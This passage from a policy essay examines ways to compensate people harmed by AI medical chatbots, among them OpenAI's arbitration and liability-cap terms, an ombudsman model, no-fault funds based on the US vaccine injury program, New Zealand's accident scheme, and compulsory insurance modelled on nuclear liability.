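A user who wants money has to use a different process. OpenAI's American terms of December 2024 required users to notify the company of a dispute and allow 60 days for an informal settlement. Unresolved disputes then went to a private arbitrator, unless they were small enough for a small claims court or the user had opted out of arbitration within 30 days of opening the account. The terms also ruled out class actions. An arbitrator is more independent than OpenAI's staff, although OpenAI chose the firm that supplies the arbitrator.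 The terms capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year. A court might well refuse to apply that cap to a serious injury, but a user who reads it may never bring a claim.

This procedure is accessible, but it is not very independent and its outcomes are poor. In a lawsuit, Paul Hebert, who runs a group for people recovering from dependence on AI, also disputes whether anyone reads urgent reports, alleging that OpenAI did not respond to four suicide notifications sent in 2025 (Tech Observer).

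If OpenAI's model were inside the clinic's app, the patient could hardly use any of this. The app has no ChatGPT button. She could send her screenshot through the web form, but the conversation would sit under the application maker's account, and she has no reference number that would help OpenAI find it. (She does gain one thing from being a stranger to OpenAI: she never accepted the arbitration clause or the cap.)

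A report button in the app could easily fix the technical part of this problem by attaching the request's identifier and sending the report to the modifier and the provider as well. Independence is harder to achieve, but Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service shows that it is possible. Financial firms fund the service, consumers pay nothing, and it can order compensation that binds the firm if the consumer accepts. No AI provider has submitted to a comparable scheme for injuries.

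### No-fault compensation funds

A *no-fault fund* pays injured people without requiring proof that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in the United States has done this since 1988 and has paid out more than $5 billion. A vaccine tax funds it, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each must appear, such as anaphylaxis within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. If a claim fits the table, the program presumes that the vaccine caused the injury unless the government proves otherwise. People whose injuries aren't in the table must prove causation themselves.

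Payments for pain and suffering can't exceed $250,000, a cap Congress set in 1986 and did not index to inflation. The program also pays reasonable lawyers' fees, even for many claims that fail. In return, claimants have to go through the program before they can sue a manufacturer, and in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) the Supreme Court held that the law bars all suits over a vaccine's design.

For medical chatbots, the levy could be small. In the earlier example, people asked 10 million medical questions a week and one person was seriously injured, at a cost of €400,000. A levy of four cents a question would cover that. Companies would still notice it, because it is 40 times the price of the screening model in the same example.

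**Weaker deterrence** is the usual objection. If every company pays the same four cents, none saves money by making its model safer. The evidence from no-fault car insurance is mixed. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss found in 2001 that American states that restricted lawsuits had more fatal accidents, but a RAND study by David Loughran that year found no significant effect.

The levy can vary with each provider's record. Suppose two providers answer the same number of questions, but one causes 12 serious injuries a year and the other causes 40. Each would pay €10.4 million under a flat levy, but a levy based on injuries would charge the first €4.8 million and the second €16 million. Someone would have to work out whose model is more dangerous, but replay tests are good at measuring rates, and the fund never has to decide which provider caused a particular seizure.

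A covered injury is also hard to define. A table for medicines advice might include a seizure within a week of the last tablet, after a schedule shorter than two weeks, but some of those seizures would have happened anyway. If 10 percent of such patients have a seizure that week, and 1.6 percent would have had one without the bad schedule, about 16 of every 100 claims the fund pays are for seizures the schedule didn't cause. At €50,000 each, those 16 claims cost €800,000, much less than the €6 million it would cost to hire a €60,000 expert for each of the 100 claims.

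That works because doctors know what abrupt withdrawal does. Nobody could write a similar entry for suicide after months of conversation, or for a false accusation, so a fund would have to start with a few kinds of physical injury and leave the rest to the courts. A badly designed fund can also be worse than a lawsuit. The separate American program for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments requires strong scientific proof and doesn't allow appeals to a court. By 2025 it had received more than 13,000 such claims and paid a few dozen.

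New Zealand avoids most of the definitional problem by covering accidents in general. Because the patient fell, its public scheme would almost certainly cover her broken shoulder and up to 80 percent of the earnings she lost from it, whatever caused the fall. Memory damage from the seizure itself would be a harder claim. She would lose the right to sue for compensatory damages over whatever the scheme covered.

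### Compulsory insurance

*Compulsory insurance* helps a claimant less than a fund does, because she still has to prove that somebody is liable. But she can collect even if the application maker goes bankrupt. In a 2017 resolution on robots, the European Parliament suggested combining the two, with a fund to cover uninsured damage.

International nuclear conventions go further by making a plant's operator solely liable, without proof of fault, and requiring it to carry insurance. Victims therefore don't need to work out which supplier made the faulty part. In the United States, each large reactor has $500 million of private insurance, and if damages exceed that, all the operators contribute to a shared pool. Together these come to about $16 billion, which is also the cap on liability. In 2024, Cristian Trout proposed a similar scheme for AI, in which developers would have strict, exclusive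 but limited liability for catastrophes and would have to insure against them. The clinic's patient would get nothing from it, because one seizure is not a catastrophe. A scheme for ordinary injuries could also make a single party liable, but without a cap.

Insurers may not want to cover harm from AI models. They have little data for setting premiums, and every copy of a model has the same faults, so one bad update could lead to thousands of claims in a week. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A small application maker could have such an exclusion in its policy and find out only when the patient sues.
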